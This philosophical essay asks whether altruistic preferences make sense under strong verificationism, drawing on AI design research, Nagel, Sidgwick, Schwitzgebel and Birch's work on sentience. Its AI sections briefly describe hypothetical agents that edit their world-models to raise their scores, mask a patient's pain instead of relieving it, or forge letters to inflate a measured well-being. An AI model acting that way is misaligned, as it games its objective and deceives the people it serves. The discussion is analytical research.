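Hibbard proved a related result, that an agent will keep its utility function if it changes its way of choosing only when the change is strictly better by its present goal, and if nothing outside can alter its program. A commenter on ike's post had argued informally that a mind with altruistic values will generally achieve more of what it values if it keeps those values. This helps explain why an altruistic mind might stay altruistic, but it does not show that altruistic values make sense, since the same reasoning applies to a mind that values paperclips.

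Hibbard's proof does not cover edits to the world-model. He says an agent has to judge a new predictive model by how well it accounts for the past, since the old model's predictions cannot show whether the new one is better. The robot should therefore change its model when the evidence favours a new one, but reject changes that would only improve its score. Both rules normally exclude an edit that only deletes the pain, though a pain variable that did not improve predictions would be harder to protect from an agent that prefers simple models.

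### What connects the variable with a patient

Calling a variable "pain" does not make it stand for pain. The engineers could rename it "rainfall" and the robot would behave the same way. If the robot has to learn its own world-model, the engineers also can't choose the right variable in advance, because they don't know which variables the model will contain. Hibbard's solution is to give the agent a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, and have it look for something in its model that matches. For example, if a utility function equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

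The search may fail because nothing in the model matches the specification, or because several things match equally well. Worse, the agent may settle on the wrong thing. If the hospital robot matched "pain" to the patient's grimace, it would mask her pain as readily as an observation-based robot would, even though its goal was a function of its world-model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates the danger of a bad model with the cruder example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

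The realist engineer can say that a match is right if the patient's pain helps to cause the evidence from which the robot sets the variable. The instrumentalist can say that a match is right if the variable rises when the patient is burned, falls when she has a painkiller, stays up when she has only a masking drug, and agrees with what she says once that drug wears off. Both engineers will run the same tests and correct the same faults. Hibbard writes that an agent's utility should ideally depend on the actual state of its environment, but that this is impossible to compute. His equations don't depend on that remark, so an instrumentalist could use them unchanged.

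The engineers can build the robot without realism, but they need something like it to say that the robot has helped anybody. Suppose the robot passes every test, but the patient is an automaton that feels nothing. The realist will say the treatment was wasted. The instrumentalist may see no use for the question, or may say that it has no meaning.

This lets ike reply consistently that the robot has a coherent goal, which is to make certain numbers in its model come out well, but that a robot with this goal is not an altruist. Premise 5 would then stand, because nobody has configured a mind to pursue an incoherent goal. But the robot pays to treat the patient, refuses to mask her pain and refuses to delude itself about her. If the man in the café chooses by a similar process, ike has to deny that he is an altruist too. And if this robot doesn't count as an altruistic mind, it is unclear what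 engineers would have to add to make it one.

The instrumentalist also has to explain why he penalised the pain variable rather than the variable for signs of pain. The robot needs no reason for its goal, but the person who chose the goal presumably had one. The obvious reason is that he doesn't want the patient to hurt, and according to premise 1, that preference is incoherent unless its object is meaningful. The design argument therefore shows that engineers can design the robot before settling what "she is in pain" means, but they can't use the argument to settle it.

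### Preferences as hidden variables

The hospital robot's designers decided for it that pain was bad. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed a design called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot has to learn what a person wants. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same score. The human's goal determines the score, and only the human knows the goal at the start. The robot begins by assigning a probability to each possible goal, then revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does.

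Suppose the robot thinks a patient is equally likely to want her window open or shut. It believes she would push off her blanket with probability 0.6 if she wanted the window open and 0.1 if she wanted it shut. When she pushes the blanket off, the odds become six to one that she wants the window open, a probability of about 0.86. The robot never observes what she wants, and nobody tells it the score. Tying the blanket down would gain it nothing, because its score depends on her preference and not on the blanket.

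This is a world-directed goal, and it is much closer to another person's good than a calm face is. But the robot's success depends on its assumptions about how people behave when they want things, and it might misread a patient who kicked off her blanket in her sleep. The mathematics also includes nothing about experience, so an automaton that acted on a goal could take the human's part in the game, and the robot would serve it just as well.

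The game assumes that the robot knows who the other player is. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) does not make that assumption. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Economists' formal versions begin with a list of people and their utility functions. Oesterheld objected that the physical world contains no such list, and that people's preferences result from physical processes in their bodies.

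He uses a cellular automaton as a simple physical world. It is a set of cells that change state according to fixed rules, and nothing in it is labelled as a person. To infer the goal of a pattern of cells, he asks how likely a roughly rational chooser with a given goal would be to pick that pattern. He then uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis after an observation, to calculate how probable that goal is given the pattern.

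Suppose that a pattern seems well suited to keeping itself intact, and that whoever chose it either wanted something to stay intact there or did not care what happened. A chooser with that goal would pick this pattern with probability 0.02, and one who did not care would pick it with probability 0.0001. If the chooser initially has a 0.1 probability of having the goal, seeing the pattern raises that probability to about 0.96. If the initial probability is 0.001, it rises to about 0.17.

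Oesterheld measures a pattern's welfare by multiplying each goal's score by that goal's probability and adding the results. If staying intact is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the pattern's survival contributes 0.96 to the total with the first starting probability and 0.17 with the second. He then adds up the welfare of every pattern at every time. His method relies on meaningless patterns getting high probabilities only for goals that are indifferent to everything, so that these patterns don't affect the choice.

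He acknowledges that the starting probabilities are ultimately subjective and says there is no "actual utility" behind the estimate, because the pattern itself is all that exists. So the 0.17 is not a credence about some further fact, whereas the hospital robot's credence about pain might be. Two altruists could agree about the position of every cell and still disagree about which patterns to help, and no discovery about the cells would show that either was wrong.

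This is an odd result for someone who set out to help others, though Oesterheld presents the formula only as a first step. He says it is not immediately applicable, and the sums may depend on the order of their terms or have no finite total. His approach needs no separate realm of minds, but it starts from a physical world. It measures preferences regardless of whether anything feels pleasant or painful.

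A later paper, Oesterheld's *Towards a formalization of Hedonic well-being in physicalist world models* (2018), comes closer to feeling by defining a being's well-being as the extent to which it believes its preferences are fulfilled. Oesterheld says this probably doesn't capture well-being fully, and altruists also have a practical reason to be careful with it. The forged letter about the sister would raise her brother's well-being on this measure, so an agent that aimed to maximise it might forge such letters. The agent would have a world-directed goal and would not be deceiving itself, but it would have a reason to deceive him.

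### Helpers that count options

A helper may be able to do some good without knowing what anyone wants. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) tested this idea on simulated agents. They point out that inferring goals from behaviour requires expert demonstrations, which are often hard to collect in large numbers, and that several goals may fit the same behaviour. They instead rewarded a helper for increasing the options of another agent, the leader, because an agent with more options can usually get more of whatever it wants.

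Their simplest measure is the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. Counting them takes too much computation in large environments, so they also used "immediate choice", which measures how evenly the leader's probabilities are spread over its possible next actions.

In one small grid, a door separated the leader from an apple and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper received no reward for the apple. When it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future, it stood on the switch and let the leader through.

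In another grid, the apple lay at the end of a corridor and the leader could reach it without help. The best helpers kept out of the way. But some helpers blocked the corridor, because a dead end offers few options. These helpers counted only the options within a few steps and gave high weight to the leader's future choice. Helpers that received a reward when the leader got the apple always let the leader reach it.

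The researchers then tried a foraging game in which two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. They first checked whether the leader got more reward when it had more choice. With a partner that moved at random, the leader had 19.1 per cent of the maximum immediate choice and a normalised reward of 4.0 per cent. With a cooperative partner, its choice rose to 55.3 per cent and its reward to 94.3 per cent. A new helper, trained only to increase the leader's choice, eventually helped the leader about as much as one that received the same reward as the leader.

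In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. Helpers trained to increase the leader's choice did better than those trained to increase its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the measure of choice gave constant feedback, whereas the reward's main penalty came only when a pursuer caught the leader.

The method also worked in a game without movement. A helper distributed three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which would use only two kinds. When the helper did this at random, 33.6 per cent of the consumers' attempts to consume a resource failed. The failure rate was 8.1 per cent with a helper trained on the consumers' rewards, and between 7.1 and 8.2 per cent with helpers trained on different measures of choice. The results varied too much for the small differences among trained helpers to be meaningful.

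In the foraging and tag games, the researchers calculated the leader's immediate choice from the program that controlled it. A helper in the real world would have to estimate this by watching. These two experiments therefore show that increasing another agent's choice can be useful, but not that a helper could estimate that choice from behaviour alone.

The helper's goal is world-directed because it concerns the leader's situation, not the helper's own sensors. But it tracks a substitute for what the leader wants, which can be a poor one. With five possible moves, a leader has the maximum immediate choice when it is equally likely to make any of them. If it is 96 per cent likely to make one move and 1 per cent likely to make each of the others, it has only about 14 per cent of the maximum, even if the likely move will win it the apple.

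The same substitute would serve the hospital patient badly. If her burned hand still worked, she would have lost few options, so a helper that counted only options would have little reason to relieve her pain. If it considered only her immediate options, it might even wake her during an operation, because she has very few while unconscious.

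## Whether concern for one's own future is in the same position

The five-premise argument may apply to self-interest as well as altruism. A man who flosses to avoid toothache next year seems to have a coherent wish, but he doesn't feel that toothache now, just as he doesn't feel the pain in a stranger's hand. If the argument makes his wish to avoid it meaningless too, it proves too much, because hardly anyone will accept a theory of meaning on which nobody can want to avoid a toothache.

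### Your toothache now and mine tomorrow

Lewis made this comparison at the end of *Experience and Meaning*. Suppose you have toothache today and I am afraid I will have it tomorrow. I cannot verify your pain, as distinct from your behaviour, because I have only my own experience to go on. This is the egocentric predicament. But I cannot verify tomorrow's pain either, because I have only my present experience to go on. Lewis called this the "now-predicament". Even if the thought of the toothache makes me wince, neither the fear nor the wince is the pain I am afraid of. Lewis remarked that if it were, everything we anticipate would already be happening.

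He did not think the cases were alike in every way. A person can wait until tomorrow to find out whether their own tooth hurts, but he said he could never verify someone else's pain. In both cases, though, a thought can be about a pain that is not part of the experience of thinking it. Anyone who accepts this for their own toothache tomorrow needs a further reason to deny it for another person's pain.

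Lewis illustrated the danger with George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued that talk of material substance is empty because nothing in our experience corresponds to it. Lewis said the same reasoning would make us give up other people, the past and the future, and that even the self would be only one of the ideas I call mine. Berkeley stopped after rejecting matter. A strong verificationist who wants to give up other people's experiences but keep his own future ones needs a reason for stopping there.

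### Preferences about future experiences

A commenter on *This Territory Does Not Exist* argued against ike that if strong verificationism is right, nobody can coherently claim to have a past or future self either, "so all goals are doomed, not just altruistic ones".

ike answered that claims about future experiences are coherent, so preferences about how likely those experiences are must be coherent too. People can act on their beliefs about how their actions will change the likelihoods, and the past doesn't have to exist for them to do so. When another critic told him that climbing Mount Everest takes a real Mount Everest, he replied that having the experience of climbing it does not.

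This is a reasonable account of prudence, or concern for one's own future. A man who flosses prefers a future in which toothache is unlikely, and "I will probably have toothache" constrains his expectations as directly as any claim could. The account also prevents ike from saying that we can think only about the present, because his theory of meaning relies on expectation, and to expect something is to think now about an experience that hasn't happened yet. He therefore has to agree with Lewis that we can think about a pain we don't currently feel, and can disagree only about whose pain it can be.

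A problem arises when ike explains what an anticipated experience is. One commenter doubted that anyone has such a thing, arguing that on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps branching, so each person has many future successors with different experiences and no single future. ike replied that an anticipated experience is his estimate of the percentage of "future-mes" who have it. He added that it is meaningless to ask whether any of them exist, because "it's all just models".

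Suppose a dentist tells a man that he has a 30 per cent chance of toothache tomorrow. In ike's terms, 30 per cent of the successors in the man's model have toothache. He would prefer 5 per cent, so he takes an antibiotic. He doesn't claim that these successors exist, and he doesn't feel what they feel. His model also contains other people, and it may give the woman in the café a 90 per cent chance of being in pain. If he can coherently prefer a lower figure for his successors without claiming that they exist, it is hard to see why he can't do the same for her.

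ike would say that the first figure is an expectation and the second is not. The commenter thought this was circular. The purpose of a model was to constrain our expectations, and now ike was defining expectations by counting people inside models. ike replied that he gets the percentages from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler programs, and that he relies on it because it has been useful. That may tell him how common toothache is among his successors, but it does not tell him why only his successors count.

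### Why the person who checks has to be me

Premise 2 requires a claim about what exists to constrain what someone can expect to experience. The claim that the woman's hand will hurt for another hour does this, because she can expect an hour of pain. The claim therefore fails the test only if "someone" means the speaker. Ike might object that we can't count her expectations before showing that it makes sense to talk about them. But he counts the experiences of his successors while saying that it is meaningless to ask whether they exist.

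A better reason for the restriction is that tomorrow I can compare what I feel with the toothache I predicted, and correct my model if I was wrong. I will never feel the woman's pain, so I can't check a prediction about it in the same way.

But the person who feels a pain can compare it with an earlier prediction. Suppose a nurse tells a patient that an injection will sting for ten seconds. The patient feels the sting, counts to twelve, and knows that the nurse was slightly wrong. If I predict today that I will be in pain tomorrow, I can later check that prediction in the same way, except that I will remember it instead of having heard it from someone else. Neither the nurse nor I can feel the pain when we make the prediction.

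A verificationist can't make much of the reply that I will still be the same person tomorrow, whereas the nurse is not the patient. Suppose the subject of my experiences ceases to exist every night, and a new subject wakes up in my bed with all my memories. Nobody could ever tell, because the new subject would remember yesterday just as I would have and would insist on being me. By premise 2, there is no meaningful difference between this story and the ordinary one. So "the toothache will be mine" can mean only that it will occur in this body, together with memories of today. Most people care a great deal about that connection, but it isn't obvious why we should be able to talk about experiences connected to us in this way and not about any others.

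The commenter who said that all goals were doomed also suggested that minds might verify one another by merging. Suppose surgeons will join the man's brain to the woman's next week, and the resulting person will remember both lives. Assuming that an automaton would leave no memories of pain, "her hand hurts" now constrains what the man can expect, because he may remember the scald. If the surgeons cancel the operation, the same sentence about the same afternoon becomes meaningless again. Most people would say that cancelling it affects only whether he can find out about her pain.

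A similar oddity arises within one life. ike accepts that the result of a die roll becomes meaningless once every trace of it is gone. Suppose a faulty anaesthetic paralyses a patient and erases her memory without relieving her pain. On Monday she can coherently want not to be in agony during Tuesday's operation, because she can expect the agony. By Wednesday, if no trace of it remains, both the claim that she was in agony and the wish that she had not been are meaningless on this view. Yet both wishes seem to be about the same hour of pain, and the difference is that by Wednesday she can no longer expect it.

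ike can accept all this without contradicting himself. He might say that expecting is simply something that each of us does about our own experiences, and that nobody braces for another person's injection in quite the way they brace for their own. But a fact about how we expect things does not settle what our words can mean. Nor can he defend the restriction by saying that her pain is less real than his toothache tomorrow, since he thinks that claims about what is real are meaningless.

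### Sidgwick's question

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised a related question about reasons. He noticed that people want proof that they should aim at everyone's happiness, but do not ask for proof that they should aim at their own. From the point of view of abstract philosophy, he saw no reason to treat self-interest differently. He argued that if an egoist may ask why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, we may ask the egoist why he should sacrifice a pleasure today for a greater one next year.

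Sidgwick thought the question was especially hard to dismiss for followers of David Hume, who held that the permanent self is a fiction and that a person is only a connected series of feelings. He asked why one part of a series should be concerned with another part of the same series "any more than with any other ...". On this view, a woman who puts a hot-water bottle in her bed is doing a favour for the person who gets into it later, and we need to explain why she is more willing to do it for that person than for her lodger.

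Hume's followers can point to the connections that hold a series of experiences together. A student revising tonight shares memories and a plan with the student who sits the exam on Friday, and no one else can prepare that later student for it. But these connections come in degrees. A woman of twenty may share more opinions and plans with her sister than with herself at eighty, yet few people would conclude that she has more reason to save for her sister's old age than for her own.

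Sidgwick was asking what justifies special concern for one's own future, not whether such concern makes sense. A man can admit he has no answer and still coherently want to avoid a toothache, just as an altruist's wish may make sense even if she can't justify it. Sidgwick did not press the question, because he accepted that people are commonly thought to need no reason to pursue their own interests.

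Sidgwick also admitted that argument cannot persuade some egoists. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can reply that anyone else's equal happiness must be just as good from that point of view. But the egoist may say only that he ought to make his own happiness his ultimate end. Sidgwick conceded that nobody can then prove to him that the difference between his happiness and another person's isn't all-important for him. Almost a century later, another philosopher tried to show that even this egoist is mistaken.

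### Nagel's argument from prudence to altruism

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that other people's interests give us reasons to act directly, whether or not we feel any sympathy for them. His argument begins with prudence and goes roughly like this:

1. A woman who will need Portuguese for her job next year has a reason to start lessons now, even if she has no desire to. She can see this if she thinks of the present as one time among others that are equally real.
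2. Reasons come in two forms. A *subjective* reason refers back to the person who has it, as in "each person has a reason to relieve his own pain". An *objective* reason does not, as in "anyone has a reason to relieve this pain".
3. I can describe the world from an impersonal standpoint, without saying which person in it I am. "I am in pain" then becomes "Daniel is in pain". Nagel held that this changes how I conceive of the world but not what I take to be the case.
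4. When I judge that I have a reason to end my pain, I accept a justification for ending it. This gives the judgment what Nagel called motivational content. If I really see myself as one person among others who are equally real, I should be able to make the same judgment impersonally, with the same motivational content.
5. If my reason is only subjective, I can't do this. I can see that Daniel has a reason to end Daniel's pain, but from the impersonal standpoint this gives me no reason to want it ended. Nagel called this split "dissociation" and regarded it as a practical form of solipsism. I may say that other people are real, but my reasons treat me as a special case.
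6. So all reasons must be objective. If my pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, so does the woman's, and the man in the café has a reason to pay for her taxi.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard summarises the conclusion by saying that if having something is good for me, we must regard my having it as good absolutely.

A prudent egoist can accept the first step and reject the conclusion. She takes her Portuguese lessons because next year is part of her life, but she can say that the stranger's pain isn't part of it. So besides the comparison with prudence, Nagel needs the claim that someone with only subjective reasons is a kind of solipsist. Adrian Piper notes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this argument works only if practical solipsism is a real condition. If it were only a way of talking, people could avoid it by rewording their principles.

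It is not clear that the egoist considers other people less real than himself. A man who is glad his painful operation is over does not doubt that it hurt, and a mother who pays for her own son's piano lessons does not think other people's children are less real. If people can care unequally about things they consider equally real, the egoist may be doing the same.

### Sturgeon's criticism

Nicholas Sturgeon attacked Nagel's argument in detail in 1974. In *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, an essay in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal *Dianoia*, William Thomas (2026) argues for Nagel's conclusion in a new way and then sets out Sturgeon's objections to the original argument.

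As Sturgeon reconstructed it, Nagel's argument depends on an "Impersonality Thesis", which holds that anything I can say about myself in the first person, someone can say equally well in the third person, or from the impersonal standpoint. Nagel charges that anyone who suffers from dissociation must deny the thesis, and that denying it leads to solipsism. Sturgeon rejected these inferences. His most damaging objection was that Nagel has to deny the thesis himself.

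Sturgeon used an example from baseball to show that a subjective reason can still motivate someone when it is stated impersonally. A player believes that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. This belief is impersonal, and the reason may be purely subjective, since nobody else has to want the runner to succeed. But if the player also knows that *he* is the runner on first base, his belief can motivate him to run.

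To avoid this result, Nagel has to say that anyone who takes up the impersonal standpoint must ignore which person he is. But Sturgeon argued that Nagel also needs to assume that a belief about reasons can move me only if I recognise that it is about my own reasons, or can use it to work out that I have one. Together, these assumptions imply that no impersonal belief can motivate anyone. Even "everyone has a reason to end her pain" would leave the man in the café unmoved, because he would have to ignore that it applies to him. Objective reasons would then lose their motivational content as well, and first-person thoughts could motivate people when impersonal ones could not.

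According to Thomas, Nagel abandoned the argument in response. He still believed that ethics can be objective, and his three Oxford lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), defended objectivity about normative questions while considering its limits. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he had accepted the personal point of view as legitimate, which the earlier book had not done. Thomas quotes the philosopher Michael Ridge, who calls the original argument ingenious and thinks Nagel may have given it up too soon.

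### An observer who knows everything

Thomas thinks Nagel went wrong by requiring people to forget who they are. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows every fact about the world, including what each person's experience is like, and who controls everyone's actions. The observer knows that person A feels like A, that person B feels like B, and that both are equally real. Thomas says the observer would have no reason to put A's interests ahead of B's. The observer would still make A feed and protect himself, but only because A is in the best position to do so.

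Now suppose the observer jumps into one person's mind at random and finds itself in A's. Thomas denies that it has learned anything, even though it seems to have learned that A's happiness will now be its own. When A thinks "I feel like A", he reports only that A feels like A, which the observer already knew. The observer therefore has no new reason to favour A. It would have one if solipsism were true, because then nobody except A would feel anything.

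Thomas admits that the story is strictly incoherent, since an impersonal observer has no self that could jump between minds. He thinks this helps his argument, because we feel that the observer has learned something only when we imagine our own self moving from one mind to the next, and there is no self that does this.

But people do seem to learn something when they find out who they are. Suppose a patient with amnesia reads the notes on everyone in her ward, including her own, and sees that the patient in bed 7 is allergic to penicillin. When she discovers that she is in bed 7, she refuses penicillin. Thomas can answer cases like this because he accepts that we need to know which body we control. If I can wiggle A's toes, I know that I can act through A, and so I know which decisions are open to me. He denies only that this knowledge can give me a reason to favour A.

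The observer's list of facts already includes the fact that A controls A's body, so "I control A's body" adds no more to the list than "I am A" does. If "I control A's body" can still be worth knowing, Thomas can't dismiss "I am A" merely because it adds nothing to the list. He needs another argument to show that it can't affect what I have reason to do.

Even if he had one, it would not make anyone an altruist. Thomas gives his observer no values, and says that it treats people equally only because it has no reason to do otherwise. It could ignore everyone's pain and still treat them equally. If "because it's mine" is never a reason, the egoist loses his reason to look after himself, but he does not yet have a reason to help the woman in the café.

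### Whether belief leads to altruism or altruism needs belief

Nagel claims that if you believe other people are as real as you are, you are committed to treating their interests as reasons. The case against altruism relies on a claim in the other direction, that nobody can have altruistic preferences unless it makes sense to say that other people have experiences. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, altruism could require that it make sense to say this, even if believing that other people are real did not commit anyone to altruism.

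A strong verificationist can reject Nagel's premise that other people are as real as he is, because he thinks it is meaningless. He can't so easily dismiss the comparison between another person's pain and his own future toothache, because it relies only on his own assumption that he can have preferences about experiences he is not having now.

Suppose a callous man believes that the woman's hand hurts as much as his own would, but keeps his money. Nagel's argument implies that he is irrational. If Sturgeon is right, the argument doesn't show this, and the man may be merely callous. Now suppose a kind man believes that "she is in pain" means nothing beyond her behaviour, but says that he is paying for the taxi for her sake. According to the five-premise argument, he can't want what he says he wants. Sturgeon's objections don't bear on whether that is true.

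## Whether altruism needs knowledge that others have minds

Suppose the man in the café accepts that "she is in pain" is meaningful. He thinks the woman's hand either hurts or doesn't, but that he could never learn which from anything he observes. In the comments on *This Territory Does Not Exist*, ike said that even if realism is coherent, we can get no evidence for it, which "might be enough to doom altruism".

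ike doesn't explain why altruism would need knowledge, and people often help others without it. After an earthquake, a rescuer digs through the rubble of a house without knowing whether anyone is alive underneath. She will eventually find out, whereas the man in the café never will. But she finds out only after she has dug, so finding out can't be what made it sensible to start.

### Acting on a credence

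The rescuer needs only a high enough credence that someone is there. Suppose an act would lower his wellbeing by 2 units and raise the woman's by 10 if she has a mind, but benefit nobody if she doesn't. Suppose also that he gives her wellbeing the same weight as his own. If *p* is his credence that she has a mind, the expected benefit is 10*p*, so the act is worth doing when *p* is greater than 0.2. He expects a net gain of 7 at a credence of 0.9 and a net loss of 1 at a credence of 0.1, in which case he should not act. If he gave her wellbeing only half the weight of his own, he would need a credence above 0.4.

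Someone who doubts that other minds exist can still choose between charities as he would without the doubt, as long as he doubts all other minds equally and his credence in them is above zero. Suppose he has already decided to give away £50, and it would benefit one stranger by 10 or another by 6. If his credence in other minds is 0.9, the expected benefits are 9 and 5.4. If it is 0.01, they are 0.1 and 0.06. Giving to the first stranger has the higher expected benefit in both cases, because he multiplies both benefits by the same credence. His doubt may still give him a reason to give less, since he has no such doubt about his own mind.

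Credences that differ from one recipient to another can change the ranking. In this invented example, he can help a human being, a crab or a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it):

| Recipient | Benefit if it has a mind | Credence that it has a mind | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human being | 20 | 0.99 | 19.8 |
| Crab | 30 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Language model | 200 | 0.02 | 4 |

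If he had the same credence in all three minds, he would help the language model first and the human being last. With the credences in the table, he should reverse that order.

ike could ask where a credence comes from if no observation can change it, which is a serious problem when two models predict the same experiences but contain different minds. But a lack of evidence is not in itself a reason to set the credence at zero, or anywhere else below 0.2. To show that altruism is doomed, ike would have to argue for a low credence, and he doesn't.

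The calculation does not help if "she has a mind" is meaningless. A credence is a degree of belief that something is true, so the man cannot have one in a meaningless sentence. He can't set *p* to zero either, because zero is also a credence. A strong verificationist can therefore accept the arithmetic but deny that it applies to other minds.

Someone who is undecided about strong verificationism might still try to include it in an expected-value calculation. Suppose he gives it a credence of 0.5, and thinks that if it is false, there is a 0.9 chance that the woman has a mind. The expected benefit is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, which is more than the cost of 2. This treats meaninglessness as one more way he could waste his money. The verificationist will object that if verificationism is true, the 10 is meaningless, so it can't represent a benefit that failed to occur. That is a fair objection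 to the formula, but a man who is still undecided doesn't have to reason as if verificationism were true.

### One per cent scepticism

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has considered how a small doubt about other people should affect what we do. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2015) gives a credence of about 1 per cent to all radically sceptical scenarios combined, though he would accept a figure roughly ten times higher or lower. In these scenarios, much of what he takes for granted is false. They include dreaming, living in a tiny simulation that will soon end, being a brain that formed by chance from disordered matter and is about to disappear, and radical solipsism. He says he is concerned with rational credence, not knowledge, and points out that he makes his case without using the word "know".

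His reasoning about dreams shows how he arrives at such figures. He thinks dreams are usually sketchier than waking life, but gives a 20 per cent credence to being wrong. If he is wrong, he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he often dreams of ordinary scenes like sitting in his office. Together these give a 4 per cent credence that he often has experiences like his present one while asleep. Given that, he can't see how to justify a credence of only 0.001 per cent that he is dreaming now.

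Small credences can affect choices when there is little to lose. Schwitzgebel once tried to fly while walking across an empty campus. He put the chance that he was dreaming at about 0.3 per cent, and the chance of taking off in a dream at 50 per cent. If flying is worth 100 and a failed leap while awake is worth −0.1, leaping has an expected value of about +0.05, slightly better than the −0.003 for walking on.

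Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to other people. He thinks that if some sceptical scenario is true, there is a 10 to 50 per cent chance that his family and readers don't exist. In his example, this leaves him with a credence of 0.998 that the person he is talking to exists. If he would otherwise have given up 10 units of pleasure to give that person 10, he should now give up no more than 9.98. He finds even this tiny effect unwelcome because it favours selfishness.

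He replies that sceptical doubts also apply to the future, and that selfish choices, such as working for money or a career, often pay off late. Suppose he can spend an evening on his career, which would give him 2 units of pleasure now and 8 later, or visit a friend, which would give the friend 8 now and 2 later. Without sceptical doubts, each option is worth 10. With a credence of 0.998 in his friend and 0.995 in the future, they are worth:

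- career: 2 + (0.995 × 8) = 9.96
- visit: (0.998 × 8) + (0.998 × 0.995 × 2) ≈ 9.97

He should therefore visit his friend. But the reply depends on which option brings its benefit first. If the selfish one does, both doubts count in its favour. Schwitzgebel says he knows of no direct evidence about whether scepticism makes people kinder or more selfish, though he finds the humanity of sceptics such as Montaigne and Hume encouraging.

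Someone with Schwitzgebel's doubts can still be altruistic. The man in the café needed a credence of only 0.2 to justify his act, and their credence would be far higher.

Very low credences cause a different problem. Suppose an altruist thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that grains of sand suffer when people tread on them. A beach may have so many grains that the expected suffering means he should never walk on it. Schwitzgebel gives three reasons for ignoring extremely remote possibilities in his own life, and the most useful one here is symmetry. We have no more reason to think that treading on sand hurts it than that it gives the sand pleasure, so the two possibilities roughly cancel. Another reason is that a vastly longer period of bliss may not be proportionately better for the person who enjoys it. This helps an altruist less, because the thousandth victim's pain seems as bad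 as the first's.

### Patients, crabs and language models

Doctors and lawmakers face much larger doubts about particular beings. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) begins with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26. She was unresponsive for about five months, though she still had sleep-wake cycles. Her carers presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained the tube in her throat or the one that fed her. When she could communicate again, she reported that the suction through her mouth had been frightening and painful, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it.

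Birch calls a being sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. A being is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for us to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. It is an *investigation priority* if the evidence falls short of this but more research could change that, and our activities may put the being at risk. He argues that we are negligent if we put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate.

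Doctors can look for signs of consciousness in patients like Bainbridge, but the results are hard to interpret. Birch describes a 2019 study in which Jan Claassen and colleagues told 104 patients to keep moving a hand or to stop. The researchers then used a computer program to guess the command from the electrical activity of each patient's brain. It did better than chance for 16 patients, but the researchers acknowledged that about five of those results were probably flukes. Other patients may have been conscious but unable to form even a simple intention to move. Birch proposes that if an unresponsive patient grimaces or groans, doctors should assume she is in pain and treat it.

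By the earlier calculation, even a fairly low credence justifies pain relief, because it is a small burden compared with the agony it might prevent. But Birch doesn't rely on such a formula, because we often have no common scale for comparing a precaution's harms and benefits. For example, a ban on research that might create sentient AI could prevent terrible suffering, but it could also deprive people of a great deal of money and convenience. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to weigh such considerations by asking whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how we treat other risks.

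Birch counts crabs among the sentience candidates, and thinks it would be proportionate to ban boiling them alive without stunning them first. He is more cautious about treating an AI system's behaviour as evidence of sentience. A language model trained on human writing can produce "please stop, it hurts" whether or not it feels pain, so he wants us to discount signs of sentience that a system may have learned to imitate. He puts more weight on what happens inside the system, particularly if it has developed processes that a leading theory associates with consciousness and that nobody built in.

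Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) recommends that policymakers stop asking whether a being is sentient and ask instead whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. Lori Marino, one of several critics who have replied, states her position in the title of her 2026 response, *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient*. If she is right, an altruist should give AI sentience a credence of zero, which no possible benefit, however large, could offset.

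In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), Adenitire objects that Birch's search for consensus among people with very different ethical views may leave animals with only minimal protection. He thinks giving animals rights would protect them better, though he accepts that lawmakers are less likely to do it.

Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) note in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that almost everyone opposes taking excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but that this agreement has little practical effect until we decide which risks are excessive. The framework they defend has eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. Under this framework, an animal that meets at least five should count as sentient in welfare law.

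### Fichte's argument from duty

A parent comforting a feverish child doesn't seem to be acting on an estimate of how likely it is that the child has a mind. Some philosophers have argued that our concern for others comes before any belief that they have minds, so it doesn't require knowing that they do.

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte gave an early version of this argument in *The Vocation of Man* (1800). In the second part of the book, the narrator concludes that he knows only his own representations. For all he can prove, other people are images that he produces himself. In the third part, he doesn't try to refute this, but he finds that his conscience commands him to treat these apparent people as free and independent beings, whatever they may be in themselves, and to adopt their purposes as his own. He can't wholeheartedly obey this command while regarding them as his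 own images, so he believes that they are real. Fichte held that the need to act comes before knowledge and gives rise to it.

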